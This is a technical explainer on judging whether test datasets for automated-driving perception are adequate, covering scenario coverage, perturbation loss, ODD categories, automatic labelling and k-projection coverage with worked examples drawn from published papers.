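# Scenario coverage and perturbation loss: judging whether a test dataset for automated driving perception is adequate

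## What a perception test dataset has to show

The perception component of an automated vehicle turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings, such as the positions of other cars or the type of a traffic sign. It usually contains a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to example data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Engineers measure its performance on a test dataset, a set of labelled recordings that they kept out of training. Before anyone relies on the score, someone has to judge whether the dataset is adequate, and two measures help with that. Scenario coverage measures which combinations of driving conditions, such as rain at night, occur in the dataset. Perturbation loss measures how much the component's output worsens when engineers add noise, fog, snow or similar effects to the same recordings.

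A detector that finds cars in camera images might be tested on 10,000 images with one car in each, 9,950 from dry days and 50 from rainy ones. If it misses 200 cars, its miss rate is 2 percent, which looks good. But 175 of those misses could be on dry days and 25 in the rain. The detector would then miss half of all cars in the rain, which would barely affect the overall rate. The dataset has no images of snow, so it can't provide a miss rate for snow, even though someone still has to decide whether the car may drive in winter.

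These numbers are invented, but the share of rain is realistic. *SPG* (2021), a paper on lidar detection, describes a vehicle detector trained on the Waymo Open Dataset. Lidar is a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses and returns a cloud of points. The dataset comes mainly from California and Arizona, and only 0.5 percent of its lidar frames show rain. The detector's average precision, a score out of 100, was 21.8 points lower on recordings from Kirkland, almost all of them rainy. Because Kirkland differs from Arizona in more than weather, the researchers also compared the rainy Kirkland frames with the dry ones. The rainy frames had about twice as many missing lidar points, and the researchers concluded that rain was the main cause of the gap.

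Other datasets have a similar bias. *Sit Back and Relax* (2023) describes KITTI, a well-known German driving dataset, as mostly a record of clear, sunny weather. According to the survey *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025), several widely used benchmarks include night and rain, but fewer document fog, snow, glare or wet roads. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that many dataset publishers call their data "diverse" without giving explicit targets for the conditions to cover. Researchers can instead train on one dataset and test on another. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) trained detectors only on clear daytime scenes from BDD100K and evaluated them on fog, rain, snow and night scenes from ACDC. This kind of test comes closer to answering the winter question, although the cameras and roads may differ between datasets as well as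 the weather.

### Terms and performance scores

*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) calls the output of perception a world model, typically a list of the road users and other movable objects around the vehicle. The planning software works from that list, so it plans as if any object missing from the list did not exist.

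Training data are the labelled examples used to set the network's internal numbers. Test data have to be separate, because a network can reproduce its training examples and still fail on new ones. The test result is meant to represent performance across the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which the system is designed to operate. In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) quote the ODD definition from the engineering standard SAE J3016, which includes "environmental, geographical, and time-of-day restrictions" as well as features of the traffic and the road. They also warn that it is difficult to generalize from a test score to the whole ODD, since the dataset may be biased or unbalanced, or may represent critical situations poorly.

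A test dataset is adequate if it is good enough for people to rely on its results for a stated purpose. A dataset recorded in sunny weather may be adequate for choosing between two detectors but useless for approving either for winter roads. In *Testing Deep Learning-based Visual Perception for Automated Driving*, an undated talk abstract from the car supplier Bosch, Heinzemann concludes that testing deep learning perception networks takes several diverse test sets, each with its own purpose.

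With each output, the network gives a confidence score between 0 and 1 (or 0 and 100 percent), such as 0.91 for "car". This score may not be the probability that the answer is right, and a high score may not mean that the input is familiar. *Application of the Neural Network Dependability Kit in Real-World Environments* (Sahu, Vállez and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that classified images of the retina. A few inputs produced internal activity that matched nothing in the training data, but the network still classified them with confidence of 92 percent or more.

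Other scores compare outputs with labels. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of objects present that the component misses, 2 percent in the invented example. A false positive is a detection where no such object exists. In many driving situations, missed objects are more alarming than false positives. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes the American road safety regulator on crashes involving Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" system in conditions such as glare, fog and dust. In each crash described in the quoted passage, the system lost track of a lead vehicle or never detected it.

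Counting misses requires a rule for when a detection matches an object. The usual rule is a minimum intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that the predicted and labelled boxes share divided by the total area they cover. *SemanticSpray++* (2024), a dataset of driving on wet roads, uses a threshold of 0.5 to test lidar detectors. Lowering the confidence a detection needs in order to count lets the detector find more objects but usually causes more false alarms. Average precision, which is calculated from these matches, summarizes that trade-off for one class of object by averaging the share of detections that are correct over different shares of objects found. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean over classes.

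Some components assign a class to every pixel instead of drawing boxes. For these, engineers compute the overlap for each class by dividing the number of pixels that have the class in both the output and the label by the number that have it in either. The mean over all classes is the mean intersection over union (mIoU).

### Why more kilometres do not settle the matter

Recording more data may not fix a thin dataset. Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg (2018) argue in *nn-dependability-kit* that merely driving as many kilometres as possible may produce highly repetitive recordings. In the invented example, another 10,000 images from the same routes and seasons would add about 50 rainy ones and, very likely, still none with snow. The estimate of 2 percent would become more precise, but it would still be an average over mostly sunny images.

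The way engineers choose test recordings can hide the problem further. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) note in *DeepXplore* that developers often randomly split one dataset into training and test parts. Both parts then have the same gaps. A network trained without recordings of snow is not tested on them either, and its score is high for that reason.

A team also cannot record everything. *PerturbationDrive* (2026), which presents a testing framework for driver assistance, calls exhaustive data collection infeasible and adds that small shifts in lighting, weather or viewpoint can cause perception errors. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (2020) also considers it infeasible to cover the whole problem space by brute force. It still supports using some randomly collected field data, because engineers can find unknown and unpredictable problems only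 by chance. That seems right, but ordinary driving is a slow and expensive way to obtain data on conditions that engineers could have listed at the start, such as rainy nights.

### Why code coverage does not carry over

Software engineers have long used coverage to address a similar problem. Line coverage is the share of a program's lines that the tests execute, and branch coverage is the share of possible outcomes of its "if" statements that the tests trigger. An unexecuted branch is a rule in the program that the tests haven't tried, so testers can use coverage to find what to test next.

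A neural network's code does not contain the rules the network follows. Odena and Goodfellow (2018), in *TensorFuzz*, explain that a basic network is a sequence of matrix multiplications, each followed by a simple operation on every number in the result. The underlying software may contain many branches, but most depend on the size of the matrices and hardly at all on the pixel values. The software therefore often runs the same lines and takes the same branches for a sunny image and a snowy one, even if the detector finds the car in one and misses it in the other. For most of the systems Pei and colleagues tested, a single randomly picked input reached 100 percent code coverage.

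Researchers have tried to fix this by measuring activity inside the network. Neuron coverage, which Pei and colleagues introduced, is the share of the network's units that at least one test input activates above a threshold. The single input that executed all the code reached less than 10 percent neuron coverage, so this measure is harder to satisfy, though how much harder is unclear. Odena and Goodfellow cite a finding that 25 randomly selected images of handwritten digits, too few for a thorough test, bring a digit classifier close to full neuron coverage.

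A stricter criterion from aviation software, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can affect the outcome on its own. Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, argue that MC/DC is either trivial or intractable for neural networks, depending on the type of unit. Tanh units compute a smooth curve with no branches, so there is almost nothing to cover. Each ReLU unit creates a branch by switching between off and on, so a layer of 256 such units has 2<sup>256</sup> possible on-off patterns.

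They proposed measuring coverage in the data instead. They argue that a condition in ordinary code describes a situation in the world, and that a tester can partition the world directly without going through the code. Individual neurons have no such meaning in advance, and engineers can only try to work out afterwards what a given neuron responds to. The argument is about where to begin, and they describe work on the network's internal structure as complementary to their own.

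### A measure of the data and a measure of the model

Both measures date from 2018 and came from a collaboration between fortiss, the research institute of the Free State of Bavaria, and the Japanese car-parts maker DENSO. The paper on projection coverage appeared in May. *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues, 2018) followed in June and set out a wider group of measures, including scenario coverage and an "adversarial confidence loss" that was later called perturbation loss. The open-source toolbox nn-dependability-kit, which later papers abbreviate to NNDK, implements both scenario coverage and perturbation loss.

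To compute scenario coverage, engineers list categories of driving conditions with a few values each, label every recording with those values, and calculate what share of the required combinations occurs. If all the recordings are sunny and the vehicle must also drive in snow, none of the combinations with snow occur. The calculation doesn't involve the network, so a team can do it before training anything. Cheng and colleagues therefore place it in the data preparation phase of their toolbox.

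Measuring perturbation loss requires a trained network. Engineers run the network on the original recordings, apply a perturbation that leaves the correct label unchanged, run the network again, and average the fall in confidence in the correct answer. The toolbox paper gives the example of a sign marking the end of a no-overtaking zone. The network's confidence fell from 100 percent to 16.6 percent after Gaussian noise (random variation in the pixel values) was added.

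The two figures therefore respond to different changes:

| Change | Scenario coverage | Perturbation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the network, keep the test dataset | Stays the same | Can change |
| Add recordings of a missing condition | Rises, if the categories include it | Can change |
| Add a category, such as road surface | Can change | Stays the same |
| Use heavier synthetic snow | Stays the same | Usually grows |

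Perturbation loss can be high even when the scenarios vary little. Sahu and colleagues worked with a company that was building a detector for pedestrians and stationary vehicles in camera images from road tunnels. They did not compute scenario coverage, because light and weather hardly vary in a tunnel and the developers could check the few conditions by hand. Yet perturbing the images reduced the network's confidence by 95 percent on average. The developers then trained new networks on augmented data and had two candidates, one more robust to weather effects and one more robust to sensor noise. They chose the one more robust to noise because sensor noise affects more of the cameras in a tunnel.

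Perturbation loss is only indirect evidence about a test dataset. Cheng and colleagues present it as a sign of the network's robustness and correctness, and they advise changing the training to improve it. But it can also reveal a weakness that the dataset missed. Sahu and Carlan tested a component that recognises stop signs on a public benchmark of German traffic signs, and its false negative rate was 3.33 percent. When they added synthetic snow to the images, the rate was 32.6 percent. This change in false negative rate is not strictly a perturbation loss, but the same reasoning applies. The component already had the weakness when it scored 3.33 percent, but the unaltered dataset, which had no snow label, did not test for it.

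A large loss is evidence of a gap in the dataset if the perturbation resembles conditions within the ODD. A small loss is much weaker evidence of anything, because the network may be robust, or the synthetic snow may have been too light or too unlike real snow to cause trouble. A different network might easily pass the same snow test even if the dataset had no snowy images.

Cheng and colleagues saw the two kinds of check as a pair, in which coverage checks ensure that the important scenarios are present and robustness checks measure behaviour within each one.

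### Two senses of "scenario"

The word "scenario" can cause confusion here because vehicle testers mostly use it for something else. Hoss and colleagues adopt a definition in which a scenario is a sequence of scenes that develops over time. In one such scenario, a van pulls out from the right-hand lane and brakes, and the car behind it has to slow down. A tester can vary the speeds and distances.

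In scenario coverage, a scenario is a combination of one value from every category. Cheng and colleagues use weather, road surface and road direction as categories, so "sunny, stone, straight" is one scenario and "rainy, tarmac, curvy" is another. A single image is enough to cover a scenario, and no event has to take place in it. Images of the braking van and of an empty road count as the same scenario if the weather, surface and direction match. A dataset can therefore cover every combination without including a vehicle cutting in, or include a thorough set of cut-in manoeuvres all recorded on dry afternoons. From here on, "scenario" means a combination of values unless the text says otherwise.

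## Describing the driving conditions as categories and labels

An ODD is usually written as prose, so a team that wants to calculate scenario coverage first has to turn it into categories and values whose combinations can be counted. Cheng and colleagues define a category as a function that takes any recording and returns one value from a fixed list. A team can easily break this definition by listing values that overlap. If weather has the values "rain" and "fog", an image of a foggy, rainy morning fits both, and two people may label it differently. The team can add a value for rain with fog, or make rain and fog separate yes-or-no categories.

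The list stands in for the full set of possible inputs, which is too large to test. Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues calculate in *CV-HAZOP* that there are about 10<sup>739,811</sup> different greyscale images of 640 by 480 pixels. Testers therefore group inputs that they expect the system to handle alike, and test some from each group. When they use the list to form these groups, they are guessing that recordings that share a value are about equally hard for the component.

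### Which aspects matter to perception

A published taxonomy is a sensible place to start. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado, 2026) describes the six-layer model from the PEGASUS project as the most widely adopted for scenario-based testing. The model's layers are road geometry, road furniture and traffic rules, temporary modifications, moving objects, environmental conditions, and digital information.

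A perception test should cover the conditions that change what a camera records, such as weather, light and road surface. A right-of-way rule can be left out because it does not change the image, although it matters a great deal to the planning software. The choice of conditions also depends on the place. In the tunnel project described earlier, for example, light and weather hardly varied.

The ODD may also leave out factors that affect perception, such as how far away an object is or whether something partly hides it. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) documents SMIRK, an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians on simulated country roads. The paper's summary of the ODD covers the road, the speed limit, the weather and the pedestrian's speed, but not the pedestrian's distance. Distance appears in the performance requirements, which call for a false negative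 rate of at most 7 percent within 50 metres and 93 percent accuracy within 80 metres. Whoever writes the categories therefore has to read both the ODD and the performance requirements.

A taxonomy can also have too many categories for a dataset to cover every combination. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026) uses a list of 232 concepts, including 96 for scenery and 12 for weather. The list is a useful source of ideas, but 232 yes-or-no categories would give 2<sup>232</sup> combinations.

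### How finely to split a continuous quantity

Distance, illumination and rainfall vary continuously, so the team has to decide where one value ends and the next begins. A boundary is easy to justify where a requirement changes, as SMIRK's requirements do at 50 metres, but the resulting values may still be too coarse. With the focal length and sensor size that Borg and colleagues give for the camera, a person 1.7 metres tall is about 150 pixels high at 10 metres, 30 at 50 metres and 19 at 80 metres. Image size therefore varies fivefold between 10 and 50 metres, yet a dataset could cover the value "up to 50 metres" with nearby pedestrians alone.

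Illumination is also hard to categorize, because the amount of light doesn't fully describe its effect. A low sun straight ahead can blind a camera on a bright day. "Night" could mean a lit street or an unlit country road, and one image of the lit street would be enough to cover the label.

A finer split makes sense where the team expects the component's error rate to change. The team may also split a value after testing if most of the misses within it come from one part of its range. But the labeller has to be able to tell the new values apart. Dusk and night are already hard to distinguish in an image, so dividing dusk into ten levels would mostly produce labelling errors.

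### Which combinations to exclude

Some combinations cannot occur, so a dataset should not lose coverage for lacking them. Cheng and colleagues exclude them with constraints, rules that every possible recording must satisfy. Their detector for cars ahead has six categories: weather, with three values, and five others with two values each (straight or curvy lane, number of lanes, current lane, car ahead or not, oncoming car or not). That makes 96 combinations. One constraint rules out driving in the second lane of a one-lane road, which leaves 72.

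Adding constraints can also raise the coverage figure without any new recordings. In an abstract example from the same paper, six data points occupy three of 27 combinations. A constraint reduces the 27 to 21, which raises coverage from 11 to 14 percent. The higher figure is correct if the excluded combinations are impossible. If they are only rare, or the team has just never recorded them, the exclusion hides a gap. Each constraint therefore needs a reason from physics or the ODD, written next to it. A recording that violates a constraint is also worth checking, because either its label or the constraint must be wrong.

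### From an ODD sentence to a table

Borg and colleagues deliberately gave SMIRK a minimal ODD, with clear daytime weather, the sun overhead, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian. Weather and light each have one value, so they add no combinations. Suppose a team wants to extend the system to this invented ODD: "The system operates on rural single-lane asphalt roads by day, at dusk and at night, in clear weather, rain or fog, and detects an upright pedestrian up to 80 metres away." The categories might be as follows.

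| Category | Values | Number | Where the values come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Clear, rain, fog | 3 | ODD sentence |
| Light | Day, dusk, night | 3 | ODD sentence |
| Road surface | Dry, wet | 2 | Consequence of allowing rain |
| Distance | Up to 50 m, 50 to 80 m | 2 | SMIRK's performance requirements |
| Pedestrian | Woman, man, boy, road worker | 4 | SMIRK's data specification |
| Movement | Standing, crossing, along the road | 3 | SMIRK's system description |

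Multiplying the numbers gives 432 combinations. The team might exclude rain on a dry road, which removes 72 and leaves 360. Even this rule is debatable, because a road is still dry in the first moments of a shower. The team could defend it by using the label "rain" only once the rain has wetted the road.

Now the team splits "day" into high sun and low sun. Light then has four values instead of three, and the number of combinations rises from 360 to 480. If the team also splits the nearer distance range at 20 metres, the number rises to 720, double the original.

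They can also change the result for an unchanged dataset. Suppose the recordings fill 180 of the original 360 combinations, or 50 percent, and none of the daytime images has a low sun. After the first split, they still fill 180 combinations, but out of 480, so coverage falls to 37.5 percent. The lower figure is more informative here. Because coverage depends on the list of combinations, figures from different lists are not comparable.

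Images of an empty road do not fit into this table, since distance and movement have no values without a pedestrian. They need a separate, smaller table with weather, light and road surface. A test without these images would provide little evidence about what Borg and colleagues call ghost braking, in which the system brakes for a pedestrian who isn't there.

### Dividing the domain into micro-ODDs

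Another way to keep the list manageable is to describe a small part of the domain completely before moving on to the next. Schäfer and Cichon (2025) call such a part a micro-ODD in *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes*. They demonstrate the method on a simulated shunting locomotive in a rail yard in Munich. Its only task is to move from one track to another and stop there. The weather is sunny with a clear sky, and the time is between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m.

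Schäfer and Cichon then divide the route into sections, starting a new one wherever the track layout changes. They represent every obstacle as a cube, rather than listing people, rabbits and other objects by name as a conventional ODD might, because the locomotive has to stop for anything in its path. The cube's edge length ranges from 0.5 metres, the size of the smallest object that the system must recognize, to 3 metres, roughly the size of a freight wagon. They test eight variations of the route and its obstacles, each with six cube sizes and once with no cube, which makes 56 test runs.

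In the runs with an obstacle on the track, the system handled cubes smaller than 2 metres reliably and failed on larger ones. The software groups nearby lidar points into objects, and its default settings did not group the points of a large cube. A tester who assumed that large obstacles are easy might have tried only small cubes and missed the fault.

The method limits the number of combinations because each part of the domain needs only the categories that vary within it, so the total is a sum over the parts instead of one large product. However, the parts together have to cover the whole domain, and the demonstration covers one manoeuvre in good weather. The cubes suit a system that checks whether its path is clear, but a neural network that looks for pedestrians in camera images needs images of pedestrians. For such a network, the method could supply the range of sizes but not the objects.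 Schäfer and Cichon suggest the approach for road vehicles but do not test it on one.

### Who or what assigns the labels

Simulated images don't need to be labeled separately, because the conditions are set before each image is made. Cheng and colleagues wrote a plugin that reads the desired combination of conditions, sets the weather and camera angle to match, and captures the image. For real recordings, the height of the sun can be calculated from the time and the vehicle's position, but a person or a program has to examine the images to identify fog or a wet road.

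Labelling driving scenes by hand is slow. Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025) estimate in *SCOUT* that a human annotator needs 10 to 15 minutes for each scene of several seconds. At that rate, their 90,000 scenes would take at least 15,000 hours. Many teams therefore use vision-language models, which answer written questions about images.

*AnchorReasoning* (2026) compared the labels from one such model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, with human labels on 7,450 frames. The two sets of labels agreed on the weather in 83.57 percent of frames and on the road structure in 82.32 percent. The paper notes that the human labels may be ambiguous, so a disagreement is not necessarily the model's mistake. Still, a combination is right only if all its values are right. If disagreements in the two categories were independent, both labels would agree in only about 69 percent of frames, and a third category would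 reduce this further.

An average also hides where the errors are. Yoo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm*, tested the same model on 800 frames from northern Europe, 100 for each combination of weather and time of day. They counted "fog" as correct for both light and dense fog. The model's accuracy was:

| Actual weather | Day | Night |
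|---|---|---|
| Snow | 89% | 90% |
| Dense fog | 96% | 65% |
| Light fog | 56% | 9% |
| Clear | 75% | 21% |

Two other models recognized light fog at night in 4 and 5 percent of frames. So automatic labels are least reliable in some of the conditions that a coverage calculation is supposed to find. The definitions cause part of the problem. The model labelled 53 of the 200 clear frames as snow, and in 47 of those it also described the road as covered in snow. It may have used "snow" to mean snow on the ground, while the dataset meant falling snow. Separate categories for precipitation and road surface, with a written definition of each value, would remove some of these disagreements.

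### SCOUT and the effect of label errors

SCOUT, from Stanford University and the self-driving company Nuro, is meant to make labelling cheap enough for a whole fleet's recordings. Here "scenario" means events over time. The labels cover 68 types of traffic conflict, such as a vehicle turning across another's path, but not weather or light.

Yildiz and colleagues first labelled 10,000 scenes with a largely automated annotator designed by experts. They used 8,000 of these to adapt a vision-language model, which takes a few frames from a scene and outputs yes or no for each conflict type. They used the adapted model to label the other 80,000 scenes, then trained SCOUT, a much smaller network, to reproduce those labels from data that the vehicle's perception software had already computed. SCOUT takes 7.3 seconds per scene, compared with 69.4 for the larger model.

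They checked both models on the remaining 2,000 scenes with the F1 score, which combines the share of assigned labels that are right with the share of true labels found. The vision-language model scored 0.84 and SCOUT 0.80, where 1 is perfect. The paper calls the reference labels human, but they came from the largely automated annotator, so the scores mostly measure how closely each model's labels match another program's.

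Two further figures are hard to reconcile. The vision-language model matched all the reference labels in 76.2 percent of scenes, and it matched 84.5 percent of individual labels. If both figures are taken literally, the model got about two thirds of its yes-or-no answers wrong in the remaining scenes, which is worse than guessing. One of the figures probably measures something other than what the paper describes.

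Yildiz and colleagues do not measure how label errors affect a coverage figure. If one recording is enough for a combination to count as covered, a single false label can make a missing combination count too. For example, if a dataset has 10,000 images and no snow, and the labeller wrongly labels one image in a thousand as snowy, the ten false labels could make as many as ten missing combinations count as covered. A missed label does less harm when a combination has many recordings, because the combination still counts as covered as long as the labeller recognizes it in one of them.

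Missed labels matter more for rare conditions. If a dataset has five images of light fog at night and the labeller recognizes each with a probability of 9 percent, the chance that it misses all five is 62 percent. The actual chance is probably higher, since images from the same drive look alike and the labeller tends to miss them together. Label errors can therefore make coverage look better or worse than it is, and the F1 score doesn't show which.

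A team doesn't have to check every label, because a person needs to find only one correctly labelled recording to confirm that a combination is covered. For the 360 combinations in the pedestrian example, that could mean looking at a few hundred images instead of 10,000. Empty combinations take more searching, among recordings labelled with the values that the labeller tends to confuse with the missing one.

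### Conditions that nobody listed

Even with perfect labels, the main weakness of scenario coverage is that it depends on which categories and values are listed. In the table for the extended SMIRK, the pedestrian category has four values, which reflect the figures available in the simulator. They include a boy but no girl, and nobody in a wheelchair. A dataset could therefore reach 100 percent coverage without any wheelchair users, and the calculation would not reveal the omission.

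One remedy is to search for missing conditions systematically. Chemical engineers have long used HAZOP (hazard and operability analysis), in which experts combine each parameter of a process with guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". For each pair, they ask what the deviation would mean and what harm it could do. Zendel and colleagues adapted this method to computer vision. They followed the light from its sources through the air to the objects, then through the lens and electronics to the algorithm, and described these stages with 52 parameters. For example, applying "more" to the intensity of a light source gives overexposed objects, and applying "no" to an object's texture gives a uniform surface with nothing for an algorithm to match.

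With 17 guide words, there were 884 pairs to consider, some with several meanings. Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger report that nine experts worked on the analysis over the course of a year. The resulting checklist, CV-HAZOP, had 947 entries.

Six experts tested the list on stereo vision, which calculates depth from two camera images. They judged 289 entries relevant and could not decide on another 106 from the images alone. They then searched three datasets for the relevant hazards. KITTI contained the most, with 76 of the 289, or 26 percent. Effects of the air and the sensor were among the hazards often missing from all three.

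The hazards that the experts did find were difficult for the algorithms. Six stereo algorithms made more errors in the marked areas than over the whole image, while randomly placed areas of the same size had about the same error rates as the whole image. The results for KITTI were erratic because its reference depth data have many holes. *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (2017), a follow-up that Zendel led, used a tailored checklist with five datasets and nine algorithms, and again found that frames with hazards tended to be more difficult. These results support the entries on the list but cannot show that the list is complete.

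Zendel and colleagues do not consider the list final. It had grown to more than 1,000 entries by the time of Zendel's thesis, *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications*. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) cautions more generally that the success of a HAZOP depends greatly on the analysts, who have no systematic way to adapt the guide words to a new field. It also warns that the number of deviations grows very quickly if the analysts go into too much detail.

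Checking a team's own list against published taxonomies takes less work. These taxonomies work best for the road and the weather. Borg and colleagues used a taxonomy from the American road safety regulator for SMIRK's ODD, but took the types of pedestrian from the simulator's catalogue.

Both remedies rely on someone thinking of the condition. Field data can reveal conditions no one thought of, and the safety standard ISO 21448 includes a stage in which developers look for unknown hazardous scenarios and add those they find to the known ones. Datasets from other regions can also reveal such conditions. Yoo and colleagues ran SAM3, a general model for outlining objects in images, on driving scenes from little-used datasets. It failed on region-specific emergency vehicles and on road surfaces in bad weather. These are individual examples without an error rate, but they would show a team that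 had listed "emergency vehicle" as a single value that it needs more than one.

When a new condition turns up, the team adds it to the list and relabels the old recordings. This often lowers coverage, so the team should always report which version of the list a coverage figure is based on.

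## Calculating scenario coverage

Once a team has labelled its recordings and ruled out impossible combinations, it can calculate the simplest version of scenario coverage by dividing the number of different combinations in the dataset by the number of possible ones. Cheng and colleagues give an example with three values for weather, three for road surface and two for road direction, which makes 18 combinations. A dataset with one image of a straight stone road in sunshine and one of a curvy tarmac road in rain covers 2 of the 18, or 11 percent. Adding 500 more images of the straight stone road in sunshine would leave coverage at 11 percent, because each combination counts only once.

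### Why counting every combination fails

A dataset with 100 percent coverage has at least one recording of every combination on the list. Few datasets can reach this, because each new category multiplies the number of combinations by its number of values. Five categories with three values each give 243 combinations, ten give 59,049, and twenty give about 3.5 billion. Recording all 3.5 billion would take about 110 years at one new combination per second.

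The figure stops being useful long before that. With twenty such categories, a million images cover at most 0.03 percent of the combinations, even if each image shows a different one. A million nearly identical images would also score close to zero, so the percentage would barely distinguish a varied dataset from a monotonous one. The team could merge values or drop categories to reduce the number of combinations, but it would lose distinctions it had a reason to make.

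### Counting pairs of conditions

Cheng and colleagues took their solution from combinatorial testing, in which software testers try every combination of a few settings at a time instead of every combination of all the settings. Their measure, k-projection coverage, applies this to driving conditions. The team chooses a small number k and then works through four steps:

1. List every group of k categories. With k = 2, three categories form three groups.
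2. For each group, draw a table with one cell for each combination of values, and strike out any cells that the constraints make impossible.
3. Go through the recordings, and for each one mark the cell it belongs to in every table.
4. Divide the number of marked cells by the number of cells that remain after step 2.

In the example with weather, surface and direction, the three tables have 9, 6 and 6 cells, 21 in total. They fit into one grid, where A is the image of the sunny stone road and B is the image of the rainy tarmac road:

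| | Stone | Mud | Tarmac | Straight | Curvy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sunny** | A | – | – | A | – |
| **Cloudy** | – | – | – | – | – |
| **Rainy** | – | – | B | – | B |
| **Straight** | A | – | – | | |
| **Curvy** | – | – | B | | |

The two images fill 6 of the 21 cells, so pair coverage is 29 percent. A third image of a curvy mud road under clouds would fill three more cells and raise coverage to 43 percent.

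The number of pairs grows much more slowly than the number of combinations. With n categories there are n(n − 1)/2 tables, and if no category has more than α values, no table has more than α<sup>2</sup> cells. For categories with three values each and no constraints, the counts are:

| Categories | All combinations | Cells for pairs (k = 2) | Cells for triples (k = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 243 | 90 | 270 |
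| 10 | 59,049 | 405 | 3,240 |
| 20 | 3,486,784,401 | 1,710 | 30,780 |

Cheng and colleagues give the same example with 20 categories, but they report 10,260 for the triples because they count only 9 cells per group instead of 27.

Covering every cell takes fewer recordings than there are cells, because each recording fills one cell in every table. Five categories have 270 cells for triples, which is more than the number of combinations of all five, but each recording fills ten of those cells. With 20 categories, each recording fills 190 of the 1,710 cells for pairs.

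### Six images from a German motorway

In an invented example, a team has six images from a German motorway and describes them with five categories. Weather (sunny, cloudy, rainy) and road curvature (straight, left, right) have three values each, and time of day (day, night), traffic (light, heavy) and roadworks (yes, no) have two each. That gives 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 72 possible combinations. Each image shows a different combination, so scenario coverage is 6 out of 72, or 8.3 percent.

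For pairs, the five categories form ten tables:

| Tables | Number of tables | Cells in each | Cells in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather with curvature | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Weather with a two-valued category | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| Curvature with a two-valued category | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| Two two-valued categories | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| All | 10 | | 57 |

Each image marks one cell in each of the ten tables, so the six images make 60 marks, but these fall in only 32 different cells. Pair coverage is therefore 32 of 57, or 56 percent. Coverage for the same images is 8.3 percent or 56 percent depending on what the team counts, so a coverage figure means little unless the team also reports k.

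Covering every pair takes at least nine images, because the table for weather and curvature has nine cells and each image can fill only one. Nine are also enough if the team chooses the other values carefully. In general, the two categories with the most values set this minimum. The pedestrian example in the previous section has 360 allowed combinations but only 118 allowed pairs, and its largest table has 12 cells. It therefore needs at least 12 images to cover all pairs, compared with 360 to cover all combinations.

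A dataset can have a high coverage percentage and still have a large gap. Suppose a larger dataset uses the same five categories but has no night images. Only 10 of the 57 pairs include night, so the dataset could reach 82 percent pair coverage. It could also cover 11 of the 12 single values, or 92 percent. A team should therefore look at the list of empty cells before the percentage. If most of the empty cells share a value, that value is probably rare or missing in the dataset.

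The total also gives more weight to categories with many values, because their tables have more cells. If the team split curvature into ten values, the tables that include it would have 90 of the 120 cells. Reporting coverage separately for each table avoids this problem. For readers who want to try the calculation, Cheng and colleagues list two example notebooks on scenario coverage in the nn-dependability-kit documentation, one named after the German motorway A9 and one after KITTI.

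### What constraints change

Suppose the team in the motorway example excludes the combination of "sunny" and "night", which none of its six images shows. This leaves 56 cells, so pair coverage rises slightly to 57 percent. Full coverage rises more, because the excluded pair occurs in 12 of the 72 combinations. The six images cover 10 percent of the remaining 60.

*Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets*, by Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues at Bosch, describes a child crossing the road at an intersection using ten categories, such as time of day, street condition and whether the road reflects light. Under one rule, a wet or icy street always reflects light. This rule reduces the number of combinations by a fifth, from 11,520 to 9,216, but the number of pairs only from 323 to 321. A mistaken constraint therefore usually distorts pair coverage less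 than coverage of full combinations, though the few pairs it removes may be important.

The rule excluding sunny nights, for example, leaves clear nights without a weather value, because the only other values are "cloudy" and "rainy". The rule looks safe because the sun does not shine at night, but the team would have to label a clear night incorrectly or leave it out. Renaming "sunny" to "clear" and keeping the cell would solve the problem, and the dataset would then need images of clear nights.

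### Weights and the general formula

So far, one recording has been enough to fill a cell. Cheng and colleagues let the team require more recordings by giving each value a weight, a whole number that expresses its importance. The number of recordings a cell needs is the product of the weights of its values. If "night" has weight 3 and "rainy" has weight 2, the cell for rainy nights needs six recordings.

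The general formula is

coverage<sub>k</sub> = Σ min(n<sub>c</sub>, w<sub>c</sub>) / Σ w<sub>c</sub>

where both sums run over every allowed cell c in every group of k categories, n<sub>c</sub> is the number of recordings in the cell, and w<sub>c</sub> is the number it needs. The minimum stops surplus recordings in one cell from making up for a shortage in another. If every weight is 1, the formula reduces to the share of filled cells. If k equals the number of categories, there is only one group, and the formula gives coverage over all combinations.

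To show the effect of k, Cheng and colleagues return to the abstract example from the previous section, with six recordings and 27 combinations from three categories. Three recordings share one combination, two share another, and the last has a third. These three combinations have no values in common. Every value has weight 2:

| k | Recordings needed per cell | Recordings needed in total | Recordings that count | Coverage |
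|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 18 | 15 | 83% |
| 2 | 4 | 108 | 18 | 17% |
| 3 | 8 | 216 | 6 | 3% |

A recording can count once in each table, so the totals are 15 or 18 even though the dataset has only six recordings. For k = 1, one value in each category has three recordings but needs only two, so the third does not count. The row for k = 3 is not in the paper but follows from the same formula.

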